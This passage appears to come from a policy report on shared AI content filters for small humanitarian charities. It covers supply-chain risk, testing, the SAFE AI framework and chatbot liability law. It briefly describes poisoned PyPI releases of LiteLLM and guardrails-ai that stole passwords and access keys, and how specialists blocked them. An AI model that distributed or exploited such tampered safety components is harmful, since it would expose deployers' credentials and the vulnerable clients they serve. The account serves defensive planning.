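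Finding flaws sooner could be the biggest advantage of a shared filter for small charities. Suppose each charity has a 5% chance of noticing a given flaw in any month. A charity with its own filter would take 20 months on average to find it. If fifty charities share the filter and each has the same independent chance, there is a 92% chance that at least one will notice the flaw within a month. They all benefit if that charity can report it and the supplier has somebody to fix it. Jigsaw, for example, publicly reported that its Perspective tool rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic, and ran a public competition to reduce such errors, which few charities could have organised.

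Other parts of the case for monoculture apply less well to filters. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared hiring algorithm leaves no more people jobless than separate ones, because the number of jobs stays the same. But filters flag whatever scores above a threshold, however many people that protects. Hedden and Raghavan accept that with a fixed threshold, a person has more chances to get through when firms use different algorithms.

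They also find that monoculture limits what people learn. In their simulations, groups that kept their experience separate were collectively more likely to find the better of two options than one large group whose members all followed the same early results. If all fifty charities adopt the first filter that seems to work, nobody finds out whether another would work better in Tigrinya. A few charities could try a different one and report the results.

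#### Two poisoned updates

An attack on LiteLLM in 2026 showed how quickly both faults and fixes can spread through shared AI software. LiteLLM is free software that connects programs to language models from many companies. On 24 March, an attacker published two malicious versions that collected passwords and access keys on PyPI, the site from which developers install Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-written summary, puts the number of affected organisations at over 2,500. LiteLLM's developers believe the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner they used to check their own software.

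The second attack hit a shared safety component, guardrails-ai, a free library that checks what goes into and comes out of a language model. On 11 May, an attacker published a malicious version. OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that security researchers found it in about two hours and that PyPI then blocked it. Rapid7 reports that a clean version, 0.10.2, followed.

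In both cases, a few specialists stopped the malicious versions from spreading further, and every future user benefited. But the specialists could not clean the computers that had already installed those versions. Each affected organisation had to find out which version it had and replace every password and key on the computer. A charity with no developer might not even know that its chatbot contains LiteLLM, since another program can install it automatically.

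### Protections and their costs

#### Fixed versions

A developer can "pin" a component to a version that the charity has tested, so that it changes only when somebody decides to change it. LiteLLM users who had pinned an earlier version escaped the attack, while those who had requested the newest version could receive the malicious one. With a hosted service, pinning works only if the supplier keeps old versions running, which costs money.

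A pinned version also does not receive fixes. The Red Cross breach began with a patch that nobody had installed, so a charity that pins its components still has to update them. A sensible compromise is to wait a week before installing routine updates and to install urgent security fixes as soon as the supplier has confirmed them. A week's wait would have avoided both malicious releases, since specialists found each of them within hours.

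The charity should number and date its policies as well. Hartmann and colleagues recommend following the example of EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, free software for testing language models. When contributors change a test in a way that affects its results, they raise its version number and record the date and reason. Doing the same for a policy takes a caseworker a few minutes per edit and needs no special software.

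#### Notice of changes

A contract can require the supplier to announce each change in advance, explain what it affects, and give a minimum period of notice before closing the service. These terms slow the supplier down and need an exception for emergencies. A small charity using a free service has little power to demand them, though a group of fifty charities might get them.

A small organisation also needs someone to read its supplier's notices. After the May attack, the company behind guardrails-ai warned users of two of its services that their access keys would stop working at 2 pm Pacific time on 13 May, less than two days after the malicious release. If that warning went to a former employee's address, a charity using one of the services could have lost its filter without knowing why.

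#### A small test set

The charity should keep a set of messages whose correct verdicts it knows, and run them through the filter again after every update to the model, the policy or the connecting software. Twenty dangerous and twenty harmless messages in each of its three languages would make 120. Software can do this in minutes, and a caseworker needs to read only the messages whose verdict has changed.

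Such a set can reveal sudden damage to the filter, but it is too small to measure the filter's error rate. If an update makes the filter miss one in five of the dangerous Tigrinya messages it used to catch, there is a 99% chance that it will miss at least one of the twenty in the set. If the filter misses only one in twenty of those it used to catch, the chance is 64%. These figures assume that the filter caught all twenty before the update and that they resemble what clients write. The charity should run each message several times before it blames an update.

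Most of the work comes at the start. Collecting twenty dangerous messages in Tigrinya would take the charity about two months, and somebody has to remove identifying details from them. The charity should also replace a few messages each year as its clients' language changes. It should keep some of the messages private, because a supplier that trains on the test messages will do well on them without necessarily doing better on anything else.

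#### A second supplier

A charity can keep a second filter as a standby in case the main service closes, or run both filters on every message. A standby can make the same mistakes as the first filter, as long as it works when the charity switches to it. Keeping one adds little work if the connecting software makes switching easy, but somebody has to set its thresholds and include it in every test, because an untested standby may not work when it is needed.

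Running both filters on every message doubles the checks and adds false alarms, and the evidence on shared errors suggests it may catch few extra cases. The charity should therefore choose the second filter by how many of the first one's missed cases it catches, not by its overall score. A model from another company with a different basic design is a reasonable place to start. A short list of Tigrinya phrases written by caseworkers may help more than a second model, because it fails in different ways. It will miss every phrase not on it, but it does not depend on how much Tigrinya a developer put into the training data.

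#### Pooled funding

Hartmann and colleagues recommend spreading the cost of shared tools over several institutions, so that losing one funder slows the work instead of ending it. Suppose a maintainer costs $100,000 a year and fifty charities pay $2,000 each. If one charity leaves, each of the others pays about $41 more. If a foundation was instead paying 80% of the cost and left, each charity's bill would rise from $400 to $2,000, and some would probably leave too.

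Hartmann and colleagues say that no lasting model for such funding exists yet, and they don't estimate what a replacement for Perspective would cost. Grants usually end long before the need for upkeep does, and a filter needs new tests whenever language changes. Pooling also requires organisations to meet, agree on whose language comes first, and decide what to do about charities that use an open component without paying. Some free use is probably worth accepting, as long as those charities report the mistakes they find.

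The funders should also agree at the start what happens if the supplier stops supplying the component. Meta started Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, and transferred it to the nonprofit MLCommons in 2022 instead of shutting it down. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's model versions and the instructions given to the people who labelled its training data. They also suggest that Jigsaw could hand the project to another group or help pay for a successor. A charity can ask for such terms before it adopts a component, while the supplier still wants its business.

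## What humanitarian standards ask of a deployer

A charity can base the terms it sets for a supplier on the voluntary standards that aid organisations already follow for treating people in crisis. In 2026 CDAC Network, an alliance that works on trustworthy information in crises, added the SAFE AI framework to these standards. The framework is not binding, but it could affect a small charity's funding because CDAC Network urges donors to ask for the evidence it describes.

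### The older standards

Humanitarian work rests on four principles. Humanity means saving lives, relieving suffering and respecting dignity. Impartiality means helping people according to need alone. Neutrality means taking no side in a conflict, and independence means keeping aid free of political, economic and military aims.

CDAC Network turns each humanitarian principle into a question about AI. How could an error harm the person it affects? Would language or a poor connection exclude anyone? Could a supplier's links make the charity appear to take sides? Could the charity still pause or change the system without anyone else's permission? On this reading, a filter that works in English but misses half the dangerous messages in Tigrinya is a failure of impartiality as well as a technical fault.

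The Core Humanitarian Standard is a set of nine commitments to people affected by crisis. The most relevant to a chatbot are that help should suit people's needs, that people should take part in decisions about that help, and that they should be able to complain. People will find it hard to complain if the chatbot gives them no way to reach a person.

Under the Red Cross's *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action*, organisations should assess the risks to people before collecting data, collect only what they need for a stated purpose, and delete it when they no longer need it. The handbook also warns that people who depend on aid may not be able to consent freely, which was the Rohingya refugees' complaint about registration.

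The Principles for Digital Development, which many donors and development agencies have endorsed, most directly support sharing. They encourage organisations to reuse and improve existing tools, but also to design with the people who will use them and to plan for upkeep from the start.

A charity could agree with all of this and still not know whether its chatbot was ready to launch.

### Where SAFE AI came from

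CDAC Network developed SAFE AI with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory. The UK Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO) paid for it. CDAC Network started the project because it was concerned that the underfunded humanitarian sector would adopt unsafe AI to cut costs. ReliefWeb's *FCDO SAFE AI Roundtable* records a soft launch at the ministry in March 2025, attended by over 40 experts in person and another 50 online.

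The project also held focus groups with 193 people in Kenya's Kakuma refugee camp and the nearby Kalobeyei settlement. One of the five authors, Sarah Spencer, now works for the ministry that funded the framework and is urging other donors to adopt it. This is a reason to look for evidence from outside the project, though it does not make the advice wrong.

Version 1.1 came out in May 2026, and version 1.2 replaced it in August and kept the same four stages, three risk tiers and main tools. Detailed requirements such as review intervals and contract terms come from version 1.1. The licence lets anyone adapt the text, so a supplier could prepare its own edition of the forms for the charities it serves.

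### The charity's risk tier

| Tier | Typical use | Estimated time | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal and easily reversed, such as summarising notes | 1 to 2 days | A short risk assessment and a short public record |
| 2 | AI shapes decisions about aid, and people oversee it | 1 to 2 weeks | A full risk assessment, a full record, technical checks and some community involvement |
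| 3 | AI directly affects people's access to assistance, protection or information | No estimate | Everything in Tier 2, community co-design, continuous monitoring and probably outside specialists |

The refugee legal-aid charity's assistant tells people how to appeal and by when, so it belongs in Tier 3. If the staff were unsure, they would have to choose the higher tier anyway.

*SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) recommends limiting a Tier 3 chatbot's generated answers to low-risk topics, such as office hours. On more sensitive topics, the chatbot should show fixed text that an expert has checked. For high-risk topics, such as mental health, the paper recommends using no generated answers and offering an alternative without AI.

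The charity's assistant, as designed, would therefore fail. It could still use a language model to identify a question's topic, then show a passage that one of the charity's lawyers has approved. The woman who asked about her deadline would get that passage and a call from a caseworker. This restriction is sensible for legal deadlines, which a guard model cannot check, but anyone whose problem fits none of the passages would have to wait for a person.

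The restriction also makes sharing easier. Charities in one country could share the approved passages on appeals and phone searches, and one lawyer could keep the passages current for them all.

### Four stages, each ending in a decision

At the end of each stage, the organisation decides whether to go on, redesign, pause or stop. CDAC Network calls these points decision gates. The people who build the system should not also approve it, which is difficult for a charity with twelve staff. Its trustees could approve the system instead, or a partner charity could advise them.

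#### Defining the problem

Staff first describe the problem without mentioning AI, for example "Clients miss appeal deadlines because they wait nine days for a reply" rather than "we need a chatbot". They then go through a list of reasons to refuse AI, one of which is that the main motive is urgency, cost or a donor's wishes, without good evidence that clients will benefit. Many organisations turn to chatbots because they have lost staff, so this condition could rule out many projects. Such an organisation would have to show that clients get correct answers sooner, and that this matters to their cases.

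#### Design

The charity now chooses the kind of model, identifies the risks and designs the service with the people it will affect. The second risk assessment requires people who know about technology, aid programmes, data protection, community engagement, protection, safeguarding and law, plus outside advisers. In a small charity, one caseworker may cover three of these subjects, and there may be nobody who knows about technology.

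If the model does not work well enough in a language its users speak, McElhinney and colleagues say the organisation should choose another design or stop. The charity might launch in English and Farsi only. To remain impartial, it would then have to give Tigrinya speakers an equally good service through its staff, perhaps using the staff time the assistant saves.

#### Development

The charity signs its contracts, builds the assistant and tests it, with clients among the testers. Before launch, the charity names one person who can pause or withdraw the system and records a baseline, such as how many dangerous messages in its test set the filter caught in each language.

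#### Deployment and monitoring

Clients learn about the assistant before it goes live, through channels they already use, and can complain from the first day. Staff read a sample of its output every month. Every three months, they formally review seven qualities: reliability, safety, security, fairness, privacy, explainability and accountability. They also hold a review immediately after a model update or a cluster of complaints.

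Anyone who suspects that the assistant has harmed someone must log it without waiting for proof, and the person in charge must be told within 24 hours. The charity therefore needs someone who can be reached on a Sunday. CDAC Network also advises organisations to be suspicious of long periods with no recorded incidents, because the more likely explanation may be that nobody is reporting them.

### The public record

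The charity records its decisions, risks and test results in a Transparency Card, which has six sections:

1. the system's purpose and parts
2. the humanitarian setting and risks
3. the data and model
4. deployment and monitoring
5. community involvement and complaints
6. linked documents and version history

The short Tier 1 card should take less than an hour. A Tier 3 system needs the full card, and the charity should publish a summary before launch, while people can still object. It has to explain to clients, in their own languages, what the assistant does, how to challenge it and who is responsible. CDAC Network suggests testing whether the card is accessible enough by asking if a frontline worker could share it with a client during an ordinary conversation.

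### Giving clients a say

At Tier 3, community participation is a condition of launching. People affected by the system must be able to trigger a review of it and have it paused or stopped. McElhinney and colleagues say an organisation that cannot give people this influence should not deploy the system. Consultation should begin before anyone proposes AI, and participants should be paid for their time.

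If ten former clients attended four meetings of three hours each, the charity would pay for 120 hours, plus interpreters. Even so, a small charity may be better placed for this work than a large agency. CDAC Network says the Kakuma focus groups were possible only because a local partner, FilmAid Kenya, had spent years building trust in the camp. A charity that has represented Eritrean families for a decade already has such relationships.

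A client whose appeal depends on the charity may not feel free to tell it to switch off its assistant. The charity would probably get franker answers from former clients, or by using a facilitator from another organisation. Some participants may also risk reprisals from the government they fled, so McElhinney and colleagues suggest letting people give feedback remotely and under a pseudonym.

CDAC Network requires co-design with real influence, which it acknowledges is rare in aid and which few large organisations have managed.

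### Audit rights and who stays responsible

An organisation has the most bargaining power before it signs. CDAC Network lists terms that it should secure by then:

- a plain description of what the system does and whom it affects
- ownership of the data and outputs
- notice of changes to the model
- liability for errors that harm people
- a right to audit the system during the contract and for a set period afterwards
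- export of its data in a usable format when it leaves
- penalties for serious breaches

At Tier 3, the contract should also allow outside audits, set how often they may take place and let the charity share the findings. For chatbots that serve the public, CDAC Network adds a right to delay updates until the organisation has assessed them. A notice clause and this right would have made it harder for Cass and the National Eating Disorders Association to dispute whether the association knew about Tessa's new feature.

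An organisation should treat a supplier's refusal of the minimum terms as a reason not to buy. Taken literally, this could rule out most commercial language models for a small charity, since a company with a billion users is unlikely to negotiate audits with a customer that spends $50 a month. The Card is more flexible, and under it a deployer without audit rights records the reason and refers the matter to whoever oversees the project before going ahead. CDAC Network also suggests that organisations join together to press large suppliers.

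If the charity downloads a free model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, it has no supplier to sign a contract with. McElhinney and colleagues say the deployer then has to record the exact version and source, assign someone to monitor and update the model, and decide in advance who would withdraw it. Published weights allow deeper inspection than many audit clauses would, but only if someone has the skill to do it.

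An organisation remains responsible for the risks to its clients and cannot delegate this to a supplier, whatever the contract says. CDAC Network reasons that suppliers rarely build ways for affected people to complain, that their appeals processes often go no further than the staff who use the software, and that the organisation is the only party the client knows how to reach. This does not settle how a court would divide the blame.

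### What a supplier can prepare

The charity is responsible for the evidence, but a supplier can produce much of it. SAFE AI does not split the work this way, but its questions are fairly easy to divide between supplier and charity.

| Evidence | What the supplier could prepare once | What only the charity can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for using AI | Results from similar services | Proof that its own clients have the problem and would benefit |
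| Model and data | Version, training data, known weaknesses | Its own settings, policies and source documents |
| Tests | Scores for each language, with the test messages | Results on its clients' messages, and the error rate it accepts |
| Privacy | Where messages go, who can read them and for how long | Its own risk assessment and what it tells clients |
| Contract | Standard clauses and audit reports | A decision to accept the terms, and someone to enforce them |
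| Participation | Explanations of AI in Farsi and Tigrinya | A record of what clients said and what changed as a result |
| Responsibility | Incident forms and logging software | A named person, and cover for nights and weekends |
| Monitoring | Notices of changes and error counts from many deployers | Complaints, incidents and the decision to continue or stop |

The supplier could draft most of the Card's third section and the technical parts of the first, but little of the second and fifth, which concern the setting, the clients and the people in charge. If the supplier filled in its parts beforehand, fifty charities would not each have to research the same model.

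It could also tempt them to sign without reading. McElhinney and colleagues treat a supplier's test data as a starting point to check against other sources, and CDAC Network warns that suppliers have an incentive to make a system look good during an assessment. The charity should run at least a small test set of its own before it copies a supplier's score into its Card.

### Independent assurance does not exist yet

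SAFE AI currently relies on organisations to check themselves. They follow an outside standard and keep records that an auditor could inspect, but they themselves approve launches and decide whether to continue. Independent assurance, meaning checks by a separate body, is the planned second phase. In May, CDAC Network said it was developing this phase in consultation with partners and donors. In late November 2026, it still described the phase on its website as the next step, so a supplier that advertises a "SAFE AI certified" filter today is making a false claim.

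The second phase is also supposed to fill a gap in the standard itself. McElhinney and colleagues have not yet set minimum tests for each tier or said how well a system must perform, so the charity has to choose its own limits. It could complete every form, record honestly that its filter misses 40% of dangerous messages in Tigrinya, and decide that this is acceptable. An outsider could see the figure and object, but could not point to a required level that the charity had failed to meet.

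Most small organisations cannot afford an independent assessment. McElhinney and colleagues cite a May 2025 industry estimate of £100,000 to £150,000 for one thorough six-week assessment. If fifty charities used the same component and split the bill, each would pay £2,000 to £3,000, but this would cover only the component. An assessor would still have to examine each charity's escalation, source documents and complaints. CDAC Network intends the planned service to be free for organisations in the Global South and much cheaper than today's prices for others, but this depends on funding that donors have not yet committed.

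### Whether the duties are proportionate

SAFE AI's requirements grow with the risk to people, not with the organisation's capacity, so a twelve-person charity with a public chatbot has the same Tier 3 duties as a UN agency. CDAC Network describes SAFE AI as proportionate and realistic for organisations with few resources, which is plausible for a charity that uses AI to summarise its minutes but less so for one that runs a public chatbot.

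The main argument for holding small organisations to the same standard is that a refugee who misses a deadline because of a chatbot is harmed just as much when a small organisation runs it. Local organisations also often hold the most detailed data about a community and have the least protection for it. People may deal with several organisations in one crisis, and CDAC Network argues that they have a right to know whether all of them meet the same standard. *The governance gap in humanitarian AI*, by McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve, adds that individual agencies' policies cannot close that gap alone.

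These are good reasons to protect every client equally, but a small organisation may not be able to afford to do so alone, because many of the costs are the same however many people it serves. If the charity bought one independent assessment a year, it would pay roughly £0.80 to £1.25 for each of its 120,000 messages. An agency with a hundred times the traffic would pay about a penny per message. Donors could make this worse unless they also pay for the evidence they require, because CDAC Network tells them to match their demands to the risk tier, not the size of the grant. A £20,000 grant could then require as much evidence as one of £2 million.

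McElhinney and colleagues offer a cheaper option that combines the supplier's evidence with the organisation's own sample tests and a review by another agency or a university. They call this a realistic baseline for Tier 2, but reserve paid outside verification for Tier 3. A small charity can reduce the burden more effectively by limiting its assistant to simple tasks, such as telling people its opening hours and booking appointments.

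There is little evidence yet of how small organisations cope. Local aid groups in East Africa took part in the consultations, and CDAC Network's *Community of Practice* describes a group whose members test the tools and give feedback. *SAFE AI Framework* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues) says that organisations new to AI governance will get a complete working baseline, but it names no organisation that has adopted it. The most useful evidence would be a completed Tier 3 Card from a charity with ten or twenty staff, and the number of hours it took.

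## Who is legally responsible when a shared component fails

Courts have so far held organisations responsible for what their chatbots tell people, even when an outside company built the chatbot. They have said much less about when the supplier of a faulty component must share the cost. The answer depends on the country, the kind of harm and, often, whether the supplier charged for the component.

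### The deployer's liability for its chatbot's words

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused a refund.

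In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied that it was liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission", because a chatbot is just part of a website and a company is responsible for everything on its website. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

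Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. The tribunal based the duty on the commercial relationship between a company and its customer, which a charity does not have with a refugee who pays nothing. But a duty can exist without payment. In Hedley Byrne v Heller (1964), Britain's House of Lords accepted that a bank could owe a duty of care to a firm that relied on its free credit reference, though the bank was not liable because it had disclaimed responsibility. A legal-aid charity presents itself as knowing about appeals and expects clients to act on its answers, so a court could well find that it owes them a duty. A disclaimer might protect the charity, but probably not if it was in English and the client reads only Tigrinya.

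The Canadian decision is weak guidance on AI. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, points out that the airline gave no evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot and apparently did not rely on a disclaimer. The chatbot reportedly did not use AI. A deployer that could show test results for each language might have a better defence.

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany held Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, responsible for what its chatbot had told a user. The chatbot had said that the company's two best-known doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, but neither had trained as a specialist. A consumer association sued. According to the judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, Aesthetify argued that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on correct information, and that the chatbot worked autonomously.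 The court ruled that the chatbot was a tool, and that the company was responsible for both the tool and the contractor.

After the complaint, Aesthetify had added an instruction to the chatbot and a keyword filter that suppressed the German word for a specialist. The court took this as proof that the company could control what the chatbot said. It also found that the company could reasonably have prevented the error before launch, because the question was an obvious one and the fix was easy. By the same reasoning, if a ready-made filter is free and takes a day to connect, a small deployer without one, such as a charity, will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected it to have one.

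The company also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes. The court disagreed, saying that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's.

Aesthetify had to stop making the claims and pay only €260 in costs, but it faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The ruling rests on unfair competition law, which covers business conduct, so it may not apply to a charity that gives free advice.

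DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may point to a trend of holding companies effectively liable for what their chatbots say, however careful the companies were. As of June 2026, the firm knew of no similar US decision. In California, a 2025 law called AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A charity and its supplier could still each argue that the other was at fault.

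Other recent cases involve false statements about people or organisations that were not using the AI:

- In Hamburg, a court held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for the false claim that an association received government money, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).
- In Munich, a court granted an interim injunction against Google after its AI search summaries wrongly linked a publisher to subscription scams, as Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains. The headnotes to the judgment of LG München I (2026) describe the summaries as Google's own content, which means that the company cannot use the legal protections for search engines and hosts. Google planned to appeal, according to So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.
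- In the United States, a judge let the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google go ahead in July 2026, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. This does not mean that Google is liable.

These cases are relevant to a charity whose assistant might wrongly call a local lawyer a fraud, but they concern companies that ran the AI under their own names. They therefore give little guidance on how to divide liability between a charity and the supplier of its filter.

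### US laws that let users sue

Several US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and Oregon's and Washington's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service, and let users sue. The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and, for Washington's HB 2225, Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026).

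| | California | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Human-like, and capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship | Designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, raising emotional topics unprompted and keeping up a personal dialogue | Human-like, and able to sustain a relationship |
| Some of the exclusions | Bots used only for customer service, business operations or technical assistance | Software used solely for customer service, education or patient care in a facility | Customer service bots, unless they sustain a relationship and are likely to stir emotions, and narrow teaching tools |
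| What a user can claim | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | The same amounts, and the court may add legal fees | Remedies under the state's Consumer Protection Act |

California's and Oregon's laws make no exception for charities or small firms, and Washington's applies to any entity that makes a companion chatbot available. Whether a small organisation is covered therefore depends mainly on the kind of chatbot it runs. The three laws probably don't cover the legal-aid charity's assistant, which explains deadlines and documents, but they probably would cover a chatbot that keeps lonely older people company, even if a charity offered it free.

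Many chatbots fall between the two. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, written before the California bill became law, warned that a customer service bot could be covered if it also supported users' social and emotional needs. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that it is unclear when repeated conversations amount to a "sustained" relationship. The charity's assistant is more likely to be covered if it remembers clients and asks each week how they are coping. A support chatbot for people with eating disorders, like Tessa, would need particular care in Washington, where the protocol must also cover eating disorders.

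The laws place these duties on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users. In Oregon and Washington, operators also include anyone who controls the chatbot or access to it, so the supplier of a shared platform might be one too. The supplier of a filter inside the chatbot normally would not be an operator. If the filter misses a suicidal message, the user would have to sue the charity under these laws and any supplier under other laws.

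California and Oregon also require evidence-based methods for measuring or detecting suicidal thoughts. A supplier could gather that evidence once, on behalf of all the charities that use its filter. A shared referral tool could count how often it showed a crisis line, a number that operators must report or publish in all three states. It would have to do this without storing anything that identifies a user.

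In California and Oregon, the possible cost is hard to predict because a user has to show a real injury and courts have yet to settle how to count violations. If forty users each proved an injury, the damages would be at least $40,000, before legal fees. Oregon's law is enforced only through private lawsuits, not by the attorney general, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*. A charity there could therefore first learn of a problem from a claimant's lawyer.

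Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists laws already in force in New York and others due to take effect in Idaho and Nebraska in July 2027. It warns that organisations that license a chatbot may have limited knowledge of its design and limited control over it.

### The EU's new product liability rules

An injured person who sues for negligence has to show that somebody was careless, but under product liability a manufacturer has to pay for harm from a defective product even if it took care. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explicitly extends product liability to software, including AI systems and software that a supplier hosts online. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A filter first released before then may remain under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether they covered software.

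Member states have until the same date to pass national laws implementing the directive. With a few exceptions, these laws may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive. For example, manufacturers normally escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time, but a country may deny them this defence for certain products. Whether victims receive money for pain and suffering also depends on national law. The charity needs advice on the law in its own country and should check that the country has met the deadline.

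#### Who is exempt

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption is meant to avoid holding back research and innovation (recital 14). A nonprofit that publishes a filter for anyone to download is normally exempt.

Software is not exempt if the supplier charges for it, or if the supplier takes personal data in return and uses that data for anything other than improving the software's security or compatibility. A free filter whose supplier keeps users' messages to train other products could therefore count as commercial.

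It is unclear whether the exemption covers gpt-oss-safeguard, despite its open licence. The directive refers to software whose source code is openly shared, and published weights do not reveal the training data or training code. OpenAI also sells AI services, so a court might see the free release as part of that business. The exemption seems more likely to cover a small filter that a university or charity publishes with its code.

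Under Recital 15, a business that builds exempt free software into a product it sells is liable for harm from that software, and the software's author is not. A company that sells chatbots therefore cannot defend itself by saying that it downloaded the filter from volunteers.

#### Charities and free services

A charity can be a manufacturer under the directive if it develops a chatbot, or has one designed and puts its own name on it. The chatbot also has to be supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a charity that charges nothing might expect to escape liability.

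Recital 26 makes this less likely because it includes free products whose supply has an economic or business character, such as those made for a publicly funded service. A legal-aid charity with a government contract could well be covered. A charity that runs on donations and volunteers has a better argument that it is not. Two charities with identical chatbots might therefore have different liabilities because one has a grant from the city.

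#### Whether wrong advice is a defect

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy on its own. A client who misses an appeal because the chatbot gave her the wrong deadline cannot claim for that loss under the directive, so she would need a claim under national law, for example for negligence. If hackers steal clients' messages, data protection law applies instead.

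Even when the harm qualifies, what counts as the product is disputed. Under the directive, information is not a product. In VI v KRONE-Verlag (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it contained advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A deployer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is also just information.

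The opposing argument is probably stronger. Software generates a chatbot's answer, whereas a person writes the words a newspaper prints. Recital 32 also says that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The rules are too new for a court to have decided the question.

A filter is different because its purpose is to prevent harm. In the European Union, a court judging whether such a product is defective must consider any failure to prevent that harm, and the EU gives smoke alarms as an example. The comparison suits a filter that misses a plain statement of suicidal intent. But a smoke alarm normally sounds in a fire, whereas every guard model misses some cases. A court would have to decide how many misses the public should expect, and the supplier's published error rates would probably influence that decision.

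The intended users' needs count too. People are entitled to expect a filter sold for refugee services to work better in Tigrinya than one sold for English-language forums. A warning on the download page that the filter works best in English would help the supplier's case, but it cannot by itself make a defective product safe.

It is less clear whether the rules cover other shared safety components. A policy pack is text, so its author can argue that it is only information. A crisis directory may count as a component, even though it also looks like information. The directive treats live traffic data for a navigation system as a related service, which can count as a component, and a directory that a chatbot consults for every referral seems similar.

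#### Proving a claim and sharing the cost

An injured client would struggle to prove why a guard model failed. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can make the defendant disclose evidence. If proof is still excessively difficult for technical reasons, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The defendant can then try to disprove the defect or the link. A charity would be in a better position if it had kept dated policies and test results.

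When several parties are liable for the same harm, the client can claim the full amount from any of them. Suppose a court awards her €200,000 and finds the filter's supplier 75% responsible. She could collect everything from the charity, which would then have to recover €150,000 from the supplier. Article 14 allows such recourse claims between liable parties, but national law governs how they work.

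Article 12(2) makes an exception for small software makers, generally those with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. They can agree by contract that a manufacturer that builds their software into a product will not seek recourse against them. If the charity counted as the manufacturer, it would then bear the whole €200,000. The waiver does not affect the injured client, because no contract can limit what a liable party owes her.

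### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's AI Act deals more with how organisations build and use AI than with compensation. Most of its safety requirements for high-risk systems apply to the system's "provider". High-risk uses include deciding, on behalf of a public authority, who qualifies for public benefits. An assistant that explains a charity's information on appeals probably does not count as high-risk.

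The charity could still become a provider if it changed what the assistant does. Under *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026 and published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, an organisation becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last condition could apply if, at a city's request, the charity let its assistant decide who gets emergency housing support.

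The original provider must then help the new one by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. If the supplier knew that its model did badly in Tigrinya, it would have to tell the charity. But a supplier can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers will probably do this, since it takes only one sentence.

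The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any component must agree in writing on the information and help that the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. A small open-source filter that only detects threats would normally be exempt. The status of gpt-oss-safeguard is less clear, because OpenAI made it from general-purpose chat models but trained it to classify text. The Commission's AI Office may publish free template contract terms. A charity could use these even for a low-risk chatbot, though a supplier would not have to accept them.

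The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law from 2024, covers the security of software and other digital products. It creates a category of open-source software stewards, organisations that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. A nonprofit such as ROOST might qualify, depending on what it supports. A steward must keep a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain attacks and serious incidents, but it cannot be fined for breaking the rules. Most of the Act applies from December 2027.

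The Act's duties would help against a poisoned update like the one that hit guardrails-ai, because the people responsible for the component would have to report it. The Act does not require a filter to recognise a suicidal message in Tigrinya. However, a firm that sells software must take care when choosing free components, which gives it a reason to check what its customers cannot check themselves.

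### When the supplier is a UN body

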